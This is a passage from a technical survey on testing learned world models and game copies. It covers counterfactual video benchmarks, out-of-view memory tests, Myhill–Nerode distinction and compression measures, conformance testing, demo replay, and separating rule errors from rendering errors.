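A vision-language model judged which ending each clip showed and whether the other, forbidden ending appeared at any point. Across 102 clips, its answers matched the majority of human raters 91.2% of the time on the first question and 86.3% of the time on the second.

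A model that always shows the same ending gets one clip in every pair right, which gives it 50% of clips and 0% of pairs. A model that guesses independently between the two endings also gets 50% of clips, but 25% of pairs. The results for five of the models and for the team's own system, Stateful Harness, were:

| System | Clips with the right ending, Rule-only | Pairs with both endings right, Rule-only | Pairs with both endings right, ending given | The same, with the forbidden ending absent |
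|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 66% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Wan2.2 | 65% | 32% | 48% | 26% |
| Echo-WM Flash | 57% | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| LingBot-World v2 | 48% | 16% | 20% | 14% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stateful Harness | – | – | 92% | 90% |

The best Rule-only score is 32%, or 16 of 50 pairs. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 21% to 46%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. A guesser would get 16 or more pairs right about one time in six, and at least one of eleven guessers usually would.

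However, MiniMax-H3's errors do not look like independent guessing. Of its 100 clips, 66 were correct, including 32 from the 16 pairs in which both clips were correct. The other 34 pairs could have at most one correct clip each, so the remaining 34 correct clips must be spread one to a pair. So no pair had both endings wrong, whereas independent guessing would produce about twelve such pairs.

A model that follows the hidden value in some pairs and gives both clips the same ending in the rest would produce this pattern. If it follows the value in a share k of the pairs, it gets k of the pairs and k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2 of the clips right. For k = 0.32, the formula gives 66% of clips, which equals MiniMax-H3's score. When the prompt includes the ending, k is 0.64 and the formula gives 82%, which also equals the measured score.

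The strict criterion casts doubt on this favourable reading. With the ending in the prompt, MiniMax-H3 got both endings right in 32 pairs, but both clips also left out the forbidden ending in only 2 of those pairs. Of its 82 clips with the right ending, 53 also showed the forbidden one. In the curtain-and-sign pair, for example, a model can open the curtain and light the sign in both clips. If the judge accepts the required ending each time, the pair counts as correct even though the hidden value had no effect on what the model showed.

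MiniMax-H3 often draws both the required outcome and the alternative, which explains the gap between 64% and 4%. It possibly does this because the prompt describes both branches. Under the Rule-only prompt, none of its pairs met the strict criterion, so its 32% may also include pairs in which it showed both outcomes.

Leaving out the forbidden ending is not enough either, because a model can do that by showing no event at all. The ending was absent from 95% of HY-WorldPlay's Rule-only clips, but 84% of the clips showed no event that the judge could identify. Similarly, a copy of the chest game that froze whenever the player pressed "open" would never open the chest for a player without a key.

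Stateful Harness stores the hidden value in an ordinary program, which applies the rule before the video model draws anything and turns the result into an instruction for that model. With MiniMax-H3 as the video model and its weights unchanged, the system got 92% of pairs right and 90% under the strict criterion. Its instruction always includes the required ending, so the fair comparison is with MiniMax-H3's 64% and 4%, not the 32%. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 12 to 44 percentage points for the gain from 64% to 92%. The result shows that MiniMax-H3 can usually draw the right event once a program has chosen it, but is not evidence that the network itself keeps track of anything.

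Even without the harness, the models in this benchmark receive the hidden value in words, so they do not have to detect an event, retain it or infer the rule. WorldState-Bench therefore tests whether a model can use a hidden value, not whether it has recovered one from an original program. No such program exists, since the team wrote the rules for the benchmark. Testing recovery in a model trained on DOOM would require pairs built from DOOM itself, in which the hidden value reaches the model only through earlier frames and actions.

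### Events outside the camera's view

State can also disappear from the screen because the camera turns away. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a benchmark built around this case. In one example, the first frame shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and the prompt describes the cat jumping onto the bed. The camera turns away, and when it returns, the cat should be on the bed.

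Lu and colleagues generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, but only 2,073 (22%) hid the target and brought it back clearly enough to judge. They score the returned target only in those clips, because otherwise a model could avoid every memory error by keeping the target in view. Many models barely moved the camera. Hailuo 2.3 had the highest score for keeping positions right while the target was visible, at 0.891, but its target left and returned in just 6.3% of clips. Gen3C, which works from a stored 3D record of the scene, managed this in 73%.

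The returned target's state is scored only in clips where the target returns. WanX2.1 I2V Turbo has the highest score, 0.777, but its target returned in 1% of its clips, which is too few to rank it above any other model. Each score averages the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to the right answers to yes-or-no questions, so Gen3C's 0.640 does not mean that 64% of its clips were correct.

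In the most common failure, the target reappears in the same state as when it was last in view, like the stopped ball in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. Changes in place, such as folding or tipping an object, were harder than movements to a new location. Gen3C's score for the returned state was 0.711 for movements and 0.559 for changes in place. A 3D record stores where the surfaces were when the camera last captured them, so it can't include later changes.

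Larger models did not solve the problem. Increasing one version of the Wan-Fun model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters raised the share of clips where the target reappeared, from 13.8% to 18.2%, but lowered the score for the target's state from 0.657 to 0.621. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) reports similar problems on STEVO-Bench, which tests whether processes continue while something interrupts the view. No model reached a 10% success rate. Sora 2 Pro succeeded in 8.1% of cases, and the process advanced at all in only 13.1%.

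*World Observer* (2026), which proposes a model that also generates a panoramic view of the scene, criticises both benchmarks for relying on a vision-language model to rate whether a reappearance looks natural. Such a judge can't verify where an object moved while it was out of view. The criticism is too broad for WRBench, because its questions concern the specific event in the prompt. Human raters also rarely contradicted WRBench's comparisons of returned targets, preferring the opposite video in 1 of 136 pairs for position and 8 of 136 for state. But the prompt leaves many details unspecified, such as how far a ball rolls, and the judge has no correct answer to check these against.

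With a learned copy of a game, the tester can get the correct answer by running the original program with the same actions. In DOOM, the player could look at a monster, turn away for five seconds and turn back, and the tester could read the monster's exact position throughout from the game's memory. Testing pairs of histories would also remove a bias that WRBench permits by scoring clips one at a time. A model that tends to put cats on beds does well in the bedroom scene even if it has kept no record of the event. In DOOM, the tester could kill the monster before turning away in one history and spare it in the other, so that a model that always shows a live monster would fail the pair.

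### Objects shuffled under cover

In the shell game, somebody hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video model's internal state retains the arrangement through a chain of swaps. Unlike WorldState-Bench, this test requires the model to track the hidden state itself.

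To follow the ball in a shell game, a model has to update the ball's position each time its cup moves. Remembering that the ball went under the left cup is not enough. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) argues that existing memory systems for long videos have this problem, because they store what a model has seen instead of a state that depends on every swap. Errors also accumulate, so a model that handles each swap correctly 95% of the time gets through 5 swaps without a mistake in 77% of games and through 20 swaps in 36%.

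A tester can turn the game into a counterfactual test by running it three times with three cups, starting the ball under a different cup each time. In every run, the cups close and go through the same swaps, and then the tester lifts the left cup. The ball must appear in exactly one run, and the original program determines which. A model that always shows an empty cup gets two of the three runs right but fails the test, because all three must be correct.

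The swaps must not reveal the answer. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) describes VET-Bench, a suitable design with identical opaque cups in which no single frame reveals either the ball's location or the swap. Its software can vary the number of cups and the number of swaps separately. VET-Bench tests models that answer questions about videos, but the same scenes could test models that generate videos.

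When a model fails such a test, it may have lost the hidden state, or it may never have learned how a swap works. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) separates these explanations using a puzzle cube with only 12 visible stickers. The researchers trained video models on the ordinary view and on a version that shows the full cube in every frame between turns. Revealing the hidden stickers greatly improved the models that generate video step by step. These models could therefore learn how the stickers move, and much of their difficulty was in tracking the ones they couldn't see. Tracking is not hard in itself, since networks with only about 2.8 million parameters learned to predict the same 12 stickers when they worked with colour labels instead of video.

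The same control works for the key-and-chest game. The tester adds a key icon to the original program's screen, makes new recordings and trains a second copy on them. If the second copy handles the chest correctly and the first does not, the first copy is failing to keep track of whether the player has the key. If both copies open the chest whether or not the player has the key, the second copy has not learned the rule even with the icon, and the recordings may contain too few players who tried to open the chest without the key.

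## Testing the transition rules with chosen actions

If too few players in the recordings try the chest without the key, a copy can't learn the rule from those recordings, and a tester can't use them to discover that the copy lacks it. But the original program and the copy both accept new actions, so the tester can choose actions for which a right rule and a wrong one give different results.

### Actions that separate rival rules

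Suppose every recorded player of the key-and-chest game presses right, right, up, down, right, right, right and open, and the chest opens each time. At least four rules fit these recordings. Two further runs tell them apart (pressing "up" in cell 0 does nothing, because there is no alcove above it):

| Rule in the copy | Up, right five times, open | Wait twice, right five times, open |
|---|---|---|
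| The chest opens if the player has the key | shut | shut |
| The chest always opens | open | open |
| The chest opens if the player has ever pressed "up" | open | shut |
| The chest opens from the eighth action onwards | shut | open |

To find such runs, the tester writes each rival rule as a short program, feeds the same action sequences to all of them and keeps those that produce different results. The original program gives the correct result. A single run of up, wait, right five times and open would refute all three wrong rules, but it would not show which of them the copy follows.

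Many game rules have a precondition that must hold before an action has its usual effect. In *Street Fighter 3*, the command for a "super art" works only with a full skill meter, and otherwise produces an ordinary attack. *StatePlay* read the meters, both fighters' health and the timer from the emulator's memory and used these values to select recordings. Of the 10,000 training clips, 1,000 show a successful super art and 1,000 show the same command without a full meter. Another 2,000 end with one fighter at zero health, half of them wins and half losses.

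Selecting recordings this way seems to help even a model that predicts only frames. Further training on these clips raised ReactiveGWM's score for following the rules from 48.0% to 63.7% with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the judge, and from 43.3% to 59.7% with GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. The model still let a fighter with no health keep attacking in one clip, and failed to produce a super art when the meter was full in another. *StatePlay*'s main results pool all the cases into one score. Separate scores would make it easier to tell whether a model checks the meter, because a model that performed a super art on every command would get all the full-meter clips right and all the others wrong.

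Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, measured how much error a score on recorded actions can leave undetected. They tested three ways of predicting Atari games: their own system, Mind-Studio, in which a language model writes a complete program from recorded play; PoE-World, which combines many small programmed rules; and a language model that predicts the outcome directly. They saved the real game's state, tried every available action from that point and held each one for 8 or 16 frames. They then did the same with each method and counted a success only if the player ended up on exactly the same pixel as in the real game.

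The tests below start from states in the recordings the team used to build the models. In each cell, the first score covers only the action the recorded player took, and the second covers all available actions.

| Game | Language model | PoE-World | Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| *Skiing* | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
| *Alien* | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.67 / 0.22 |
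| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.51 / 0.26 |

On *Assault*, PoE-World and Mind-Studio both scored perfectly on the recorded actions, although PoE-World was wrong about two thirds of all actions. In a session with randomly chosen actions, PoE-World's score for the action taken fell to 0.33, while Mind-Studio's was 0.98. PoE-World's perfect score therefore depended on which actions the recorded player took.

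Trying every action from a saved state tests one decision at a time and takes little compute. It doesn't test combinations of decisions, such as fetching the key and then opening the chest. Dong and colleagues also compare only the player's position, so a model can get a perfect score even if it moves the enemies wrongly.

### States defined by what can happen next

A list of rival rules includes only rules the tester has thought of. Automata theory offers a more systematic way to find useful tests. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs Σ, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a sequence of inputs one at a time and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state in F. For a board game, the inputs are moves, and the automaton accepts exactly the legal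 sequences of moves. An illegal move sends it to a rejecting state that it can't leave.

Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x, the automaton either accepts both s₁x and s₂x or rejects both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that the smallest automaton for the game has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. Any two of its states therefore have a distinguishing sequence, which one state accepts and the other rejects.

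The idea also works for machines that produce an output, such as a frame, after every input. As *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) explains, each such machine has a unique smallest version, and if that version has n states, any two of them can be told apart with at most n − 1 inputs. For the twenty states of the key-and-chest game, the limit is 19. The hardest pair to tell apart needs six inputs. In cell 0, a player with the key and a player without it must both walk right five times and press "open" before their frames differ.

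Checking the next step alone would miss this difference. From cell 0, every single action gives the same frame with or without the key.

### Almost perfect prediction without the rules

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test networks that predict sequences. They say a model recovers an automaton if, after every valid history, the model can generate exactly the continuations that the automaton accepts.

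They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-step prediction, meaning that after every valid history the model gives a positive probability to every valid next step and to no other. A continuation is valid only if each of its steps is valid, so a model that is right about every step after every possible history is also right about whole continuations. The converse holds because a single step is itself a short continuation.

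A model can make valid predictions 99% of the time without having nearly recovered the automaton, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, and continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is a column number, and it is valid unless that column is full. The state is the number of discs in each column.

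Now take a model that ignores the game completely and gives each column a probability of 1/7 every time. With n = 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. In 1,000⁷ of them no column is full, which is a share of

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

The model's set of valid moves is exactly right on all of these boards. It gets more than 99% of boards right without storing any discs.

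A board with 996 discs in column 1 and a board with 997 both allow three more discs in that column. A fourth fits only on the first board, so the shortest sequence that distinguishes the boards has four moves. For another pair of boards that the paper describes, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so can't distinguish them. A tester who picks sequences at random would learn very little from most of them.

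### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore score a model only on sequences that distinguish one state from another. For two states q₁ and q₂, they define the Myhill–Nerode boundary as the set of continuations that q₁ accepts and q₂ rejects, each cut off at the first step where the two states disagree. In the example above, four discs in column 1 form one such continuation. The model's own boundary for any two histories s₁ and s₂ is the set of continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.

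They compare the two boundaries using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that actually separates q₁ from q₂. A trained network gives every step at least a tiny probability, so the team counts a step as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1%.

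The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both, so its boundary should be empty. In the key-and-chest game, a player can take the key and walk straight to the chest, or take the key, return to cell 0 and then walk to the chest. Both routes end in the same state, so any later actions should have the same results after either one.

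The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and measures how well the model's boundary matches the true one. The counterfactual pairs are a special case in which the two states also have the same current frame.

A model needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 model that gives all seven moves equal probability passes every compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall on distinction is zero. A model that treated every history as a new situation could have high recall on distinction but fail the compression tests.

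### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned New York taxi rides into sequences of directions. Each sequence gives a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" or "east", then an end marker. The true automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, giving about 21 million states.

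The team trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three kinds of routes: shortest paths between two points, "noisy" shortest paths calculated after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks through the streets. The team then asked for routes between new pairs of points. In one test, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a detour. A route counted as valid if it followed real streets to the destination.

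| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a random detour at each turn | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

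(The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, and none of the models is perfect.)

The shortest-path model had never seen the pairs of points in the test, yet 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, it completed only 69% of its routes. Its training sequences average about 41 entries, or roughly 38 turns. If the test routes are about as long, about 68% of them (0.99³⁸) would have had no detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made the model fail.

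When the team raised the detour rate to 10% of turns and always chose the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the two models trained on shortest paths completed only 6% and 4% of routes. The model trained on random walks still completed all of them.

The team also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their true places and sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of points. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route was otherwise impossible. Even so, the map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the team randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. These routes gave a map much closer to Manhattan. The model's errors therefore do not look like occasional mistakes by a system that has the right map. The drawings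 are less conclusive than the detour test, because a model's routes need not correspond to any fixed map.

The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states but handled nearly every detour until the detours became very frequent. Its compression failures appear only when the tester looks more than one turn ahead. A low compression score proves that the model treats equivalent histories differently, but some of those differences matter little to a particular user.

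Random walks probably helped because they include combinations of streets that an efficient driver avoids. The random-walk model also had more data than the other two, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The noisy-path model was the same size as the random-walk model and had more than a third as much data, yet it did no better than the shortest-path model on most measures. Models trained on the board game Othello show a similar contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98. When the team replaced one move in ten at random, the championship model finished 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the model trained on artificial games.

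This suggests that someone recording a program in order to copy it should include players who act at random as well as skilled ones.

### From legal moves to frames

Vafa and colleagues' measures depend on which moves are legal. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) also relies on legality, comparing chess positions by their sets of valid continuations. Most games played with a keyboard have no illegal moves in this sense. A player can press "open" anywhere, and if there is no chest, nothing happens.

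The method still works if the tester checks outputs instead of legality. A Mealy machine is an automaton with an output function λ in place of accepting states. In state q, an input a leads to the next state δ(q, a) and produces the output λ(q, a). For a game, the output is the next frame, so a distinguishing sequence is any sequence of actions that produces a different frame at some point.

To test a copy for distinction, the tester runs the original program to find two histories that lead to different states, searches for a short sequence of actions that produces different frames from those states, and checks whether the copy produces the right frames in both cases. To test for compression, the tester finds two histories that lead to the same state and plays the same actions after each. The copy's two sets of frames should match each other, and they should also match the original's, because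 a copy that always shows a blank screen would also produce two matching sets.

A learned copy that starts each frame from random noise never draws exactly the same pixels twice, so an exact comparison of frames would always fail. The tester can instead classify the outcome, for example as an open or a shut chest. Alternatively, the tester can measure how much the copy's frames vary when it repeats the same history, and count a difference between two histories as an error only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

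The other difficulty is deciding when two states of the original are the same. If a program counts the seconds since it started, its memory is never in exactly the same state twice. The tester has to ignore stored values that have no effect on later frames, and needs either the source code or many experiments to identify them.

### How many tests are enough

Passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a machine is equivalent to the original. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next one, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*.

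A proof therefore needs an assumption about the copy, usually a limit on how many states it has. This work goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper. Chow (in 1978) and Vasilevskii independently found a practical way to construct the tests, now called the W-method. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a black box that passes the tests and has no more states than the specification must be behaviourally equivalent to it.

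The key-and-chest game is small enough to show how this works:

1. Find one action sequence that leads to each of the twenty states.
2. After each of these sequences, try each of the six actions. This gives 120 combinations and covers every transition.
3. After each combination, identify the state that the copy has reached. One fixed sequence does this: wait, down, right five times, open. The first frame shows where the player was, the frame before the last shows whether the chest was already open, and the last frame shows whether the player had the key.

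Running the same check from the start, without any actions before it, brings the total to 121 tests. If a deterministic copy with at most twenty states gives the right frames in every test, it will do so for every possible sequence of actions. The tester must be able to restart the copy before each test.

The number of tests grows quickly if the copy may have more states than the original. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it is at most of the order of n² · kᵉ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, k is the number of inputs and e is the number of extra states. Each extra state multiplies this limit by the number of inputs, here six. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states. For the key-and-chest game, that would mean twenty extra states and about 20 × 6²¹,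 or 4 × 10¹⁷, tests.

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that an upper limit on the number of states is hard to estimate even for ordinary software. For a neural network, a limit is easy to find but too large to be useful. A copy of the key-and-chest game that takes the last 64 actions as input can receive 6⁶⁴ different action histories, about 6 × 10⁴⁹, even without counting the frames.

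Instead of limiting the number of states, Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the copy can be reached by one of a set of known sequences followed by at most k arbitrary actions. They prove that some existing test methods, including the W-method, cover all the machines that satisfy this assumption. For the key-and-chest game with k = 2, a little over 4,000 tests cover copies that satisfy the assumption and have up to about 700 states, instead of only 22. The assumption is reasonable for faults that appear soon after ordinary play, but the tests can't rule out a fault that needs a long and unusual sequence.

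Moore used combination locks to illustrate such faults. Suppose a secret door has 4 buttons and opens only after the right 10 presses. There are

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

possible sequences. A tester who tries 10,000 random ones, starting afresh each time, has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95%

of opening the door. A copy with no secret door at all would therefore pass all 10,000 tests about 99 times out of 100. Yet the lock itself is tiny. It needs only eleven states, one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 10.

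DOOM has a lock of this kind. Typing the ten-letter code "idspispopd" lets the player walk through walls, and pressing letters at random is unlikely to produce it.

With access to the original program, a tester can read a lock's code in the source and check the copy with a single run. But the copy may contain a lock that the original doesn't have, and the original's source doesn't show where to look for it. Learned copies can acquire false rules, as GameNGen did when enemies appeared after the player shot in an empty room. Someone happened to notice that rule because shooting is common, but a false rule with a rarer trigger could go unnoticed for a long time.

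### Replaying the same key presses

Long sessions test many rules in combination. Instead of inventing every action, a tester can record a player's inputs in the original program, feed them to the copy and compare the two after every step.

DOOM's demo files are a well-known example from ordinary software. A demo stores the player's inputs for each step of the game, at 35 steps a second, instead of video. The engine plays the session back by running the game again with those inputs. This works because DOOM takes its random numbers from a fixed table of 256 values and starts from the same place in the table each time.

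If an engine's rules differ even slightly, playback soon stops matching the original game. Suppose a change in the collision rules makes one shot miss. The monster survives, and its next moves use up numbers from the random number table, so everything else in the level receives different numbers. Before long, the recorded inputs make the player run into walls and fire at nothing. Some modern versions of the engine therefore keep the old rules, including the bugs, as an option for playing old demos.

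A small error in the rules thus becomes obvious in a long enough session, which makes replay a sensitive test. The most useful result is the first step at which the two states differ. Later differences provide little information, because the player chose the remaining inputs for a situation the copy is no longer in. At the first difference, the tester can reset the copy to the original's state and continue, so that one error doesn't hide the rest.

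With a system like MASS, which stores explicit records, the tester can compare states field by field. GameNGen outputs only frames, so the tester can read just a few values, such as health and ammunition. To realign it with the original, the tester gives it the original's last 64 frames and actions. Even a demo that matches the original to the end is evidence only for the rules its player used.

Comparing states field by field has its own pitfall, which Lin and Zhang (2026) measured in *SCRATCHWORLD*. The benchmark uses projects in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, and contains 892 test cases. They obtained every correct answer by running the project in a fixed version of the Scratch software, and kept a case only if a second run gave the same result.

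In one of the paper's examples, a player moves a basket to catch falling apples. The state has 496 fields. When the player presses the right arrow with the basket at x = 208, the rule adds 40, but the edge of the stage stops the basket at 240. There it touches an apple, and the score rises from 7 to 8. In total, six fields change. A model that repeats the present state gets the other 490 right and scores 98.8%. A model that adds 40 without accounting for the edge, and so predicts 248, gets the same score.

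Lin and Zhang therefore give credit only for the fields that change. A prediction must name the right field and its new value, and the final score, called F₁, combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R). Repeating the present state scores 91.4% on the ordinary measure for longer sequences of actions, and 0% on changed fields after a single action. (The two figures come from different sets of cases.)

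The benchmark tests language models that receive the state as text, not networks that learned from recordings. Seven models had to predict an action's effect without seeing the program. The best, Opus-5, scored 30.0% on changed fields in artificial projects, though that set has only 17 cases. All seven scored 0.0% on 72 cases from real projects. When Lin and Zhang showed the models the complete program for the artificial projects, every score rose, but the highest was only 55.4%, so having the rules was evidently not enough for the models to apply them correctly.

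A score for changed fields alone would reward models that predict a change every time, so a test also needs cases where nothing changes, such as when the player presses "open" without the key. In another part of the benchmark, Lin and Zhang altered something in the situation and asked for the new result. Kimi-K3 had the best score where something changed, at 40.4%, but recognised only 37.0% of the cases where nothing changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognised all the cases where nothing changed, but scored 19.7% where something did.

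The same problem affects *Mind-Studio*'s score over all actions. In live play on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model that predicts outcomes directly scored 0.31, while the Mind-Studio program scored 0.25. But the language model was right 99% of the time when the player did nothing or pressed the fire button, and never when the player moved left or right. A model can get such a score largely by predicting that the player stays in place.

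### Rules that involve chance

A replay has one correct outcome only if the tester controls every source of chance. In Scratch, this means fixing the random numbers, the clock and some identifiers that the software assigns while it runs. In an emulator, restoring a saved state is enough to make the original repeat exactly.

This doesn't make a learned copy repeat the original's random events. A model such as GameNGen draws its own random noise, and no setting of that noise corresponds to a given place in DOOM's table. Dong and colleagues found that their programs, which had no randomness, couldn't represent random enemy movements, so an action that looked safe in the model could still fail in the real game.

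The tester then has to compare how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a chest contains gold with probability 25% and silver otherwise. A copy that always shows silver matches a single recorded run 75% of the time. A perfect copy, which draws its own prize with the right probabilities, matches it only

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. Scoring against one recording therefore favours the wrong copy.

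Instead, the tester runs the original many times from the same state, with a different random seed each time, and runs the copy equally often. The difference between the two shares of gold has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 100 runs of each, and about 4 points with 1,000 runs of each. Rare outcomes need far more runs because they seldom occur, just as random tries seldom open the lock.

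The frequencies of single outcomes can also be right while the rule is wrong. In the original, the prize stays the same once the game has chosen it. A faulty copy might choose again whenever the player walks away and comes back. It would still show gold on 25% of visits, the same as the original, so the tester has to compare two visits in the same run to catch the error. The faulty copy shows gold on one visit and silver on the other in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of runs, which never happens in the original.

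## Telling errors in the rules from errors in the drawing

Suppose a player has the key and presses "open", but the copy shows a shut chest. The frame alone doesn't show whether the copy has the wrong rule or opened the chest in its internal state and then drew it badly.

If the copy keeps its state separate from its renderer, the tester can tell whether an error is in the rules or the drawing by swapping parts with the original program. Let s be the original's state after a sequence of actions, ŝ the state the copy predicts after the same sequence, V the original renderer, and V′ the learned one.

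| Picture | Compared with | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|---|
| V′(s): true state, learned renderer | V(s) | an error in the drawing |
| V(ŝ): predicted state, original renderer | V(s) | an error in the state, and so in the rules |
| V′(ŝ): both learned parts | V(s) | an error somewhere in the copy |
| V′(ŝ): both learned parts | V(ŝ) | an error in drawing the states that the copy itself produces |

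The error is in the rule if V(ŝ) shows a shut chest, and in the renderer if V(ŝ) shows an open chest but V′(ŝ) shows a shut one. The last row is useful because a renderer trained on true states may draw those well and still fail on slightly wrong states.

If the two programs use different formats for the state, the tester needs a translation such as φ to make the exchange, and a mistake in the translation will look like a mistake in the rules.

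The original renderer also does not draw hidden state. If the copy's state loses the key while the player walks to the chest, V(ŝ) and V(s) stay identical until the player presses "open". The tester should therefore compare the two states field by field, as well as comparing their pictures.

### The exchange test on MASS

Cai and colleagues ran this test on MASS, whose Logic Engine and renderer are separate networks. Their reference renderer drew each state as a colour-coded map of cells. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, was then told to ignore style and score from 0 to 100 how well the content of two pictures matched. *Crate Pusher* is a game of pushing crates around a board.

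| Game | Test | 1 step | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Snake* | Rules: V(ŝ) against V(s) | 100.0 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *Snake* | Drawing of true states: V′(s) against V(s) | 68.8 | 71.2 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 66.2 |
| *Snake* | Drawing of predicted states: V′(ŝ) against V(ŝ) | 53.8 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 48.8 | 30.6 |
| *Snake* | Whole copy: V′(ŝ) against V(s) | 55.6 | 51.2 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
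| *Crate Pusher* | Rules | 78.1 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| *Crate Pusher* | Drawing of true states | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| *Crate Pusher* | Drawing of predicted states | 78.8 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| *Crate Pusher* | Whole copy | 69.4 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

In *Snake*, the whole copy scores 51.2 after 100 steps while the rules still score 91.2, so most of the loss at that point comes from the drawing. By step 600 the rules score 1.2, and a better renderer would not help. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the decay to the learned rules because the renderer's score on true states does not decline steadily.

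That explanation is incomplete for *Crate Pusher*. The renderer averages 95 on true states but only 7.5 on the states predicted after 100 steps, even though its output is compared with a correct drawing of the same wrong state. The rules produce a wrong state, and the renderer then fails to draw it. The predicted states may contain arrangements of crates that never occurred in the renderer's training data.

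The scores are rough because each test of true states used only ten pictures per horizon, so one bad verdict can move the average by ten points. For *Snake*, the judge also had to compare an ordinary game picture with a coloured map, so the scores near 69 don't mean that the renderer gets 31% of the content wrong. Having the judge compare the real game's picture with the map of the same state would show how much it deducts for the difference in format.

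Missing inputs can also look like wrong rules. Cai and colleagues had the Logic Engine continue a 1,024-player *Snake* world from a correct state for up to eight steps. Given every player's recorded actions, it matched the visible part of the real game exactly. When they kept the same learned rules but supplied only one player's actions and withheld new food, agreement fell to 0.815 after one step and 0.429 after eight.

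### Reading the state back from the frames

GameNGen has no separate state to exchange. To test a model like this, the tester needs a parser, a program that reads a frame and returns the state variables visible in it. The tester can then compare the variables parsed from the copy's frames with the original's state, ignoring differences in colour or sharpness that don't affect those variables.

Bamford and Lucas (2020), in *Neural Game Engine*, trained a network on the pixels of grid games such as *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used a simple parser to match each square of a generated frame to the closest tile in the game's known set, so a slightly blurred wall still counted as a wall.

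The model scored a perfect 1.0 on tiles in *Sokoban*, including 500-step runs on boards of up to 100 × 100 squares, much larger than those in its training data. In *Aliens*, where enemies fire at random and appear from unmarked places, it scored 0.73. In *Clusters*, every tile was right, but a separate network that predicted the player's reward scored zero. The parser can't detect such errors because the reward isn't drawn on the board.

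The model had no memory apart from its last frame. Bamford and Lucas describe how, if the player's picture changes after picking up a key, the model learns that the player can now open a door, but if the picture stays the same, the model has no record of the key at the next step. The same failure would occur in the key-and-chest game.

A parser makes mistakes of its own, and the tester has to measure them on frames whose state is known. They add up quickly. Suppose a parser reads each cell correctly 99% of the time and a frame shows 31 × 31 = 961 cells. It will misread almost ten cells per frame on average, and if the errors are independent, it will read a perfect frame without any mistake only

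0.99⁹⁶¹ ≈ 0.006%

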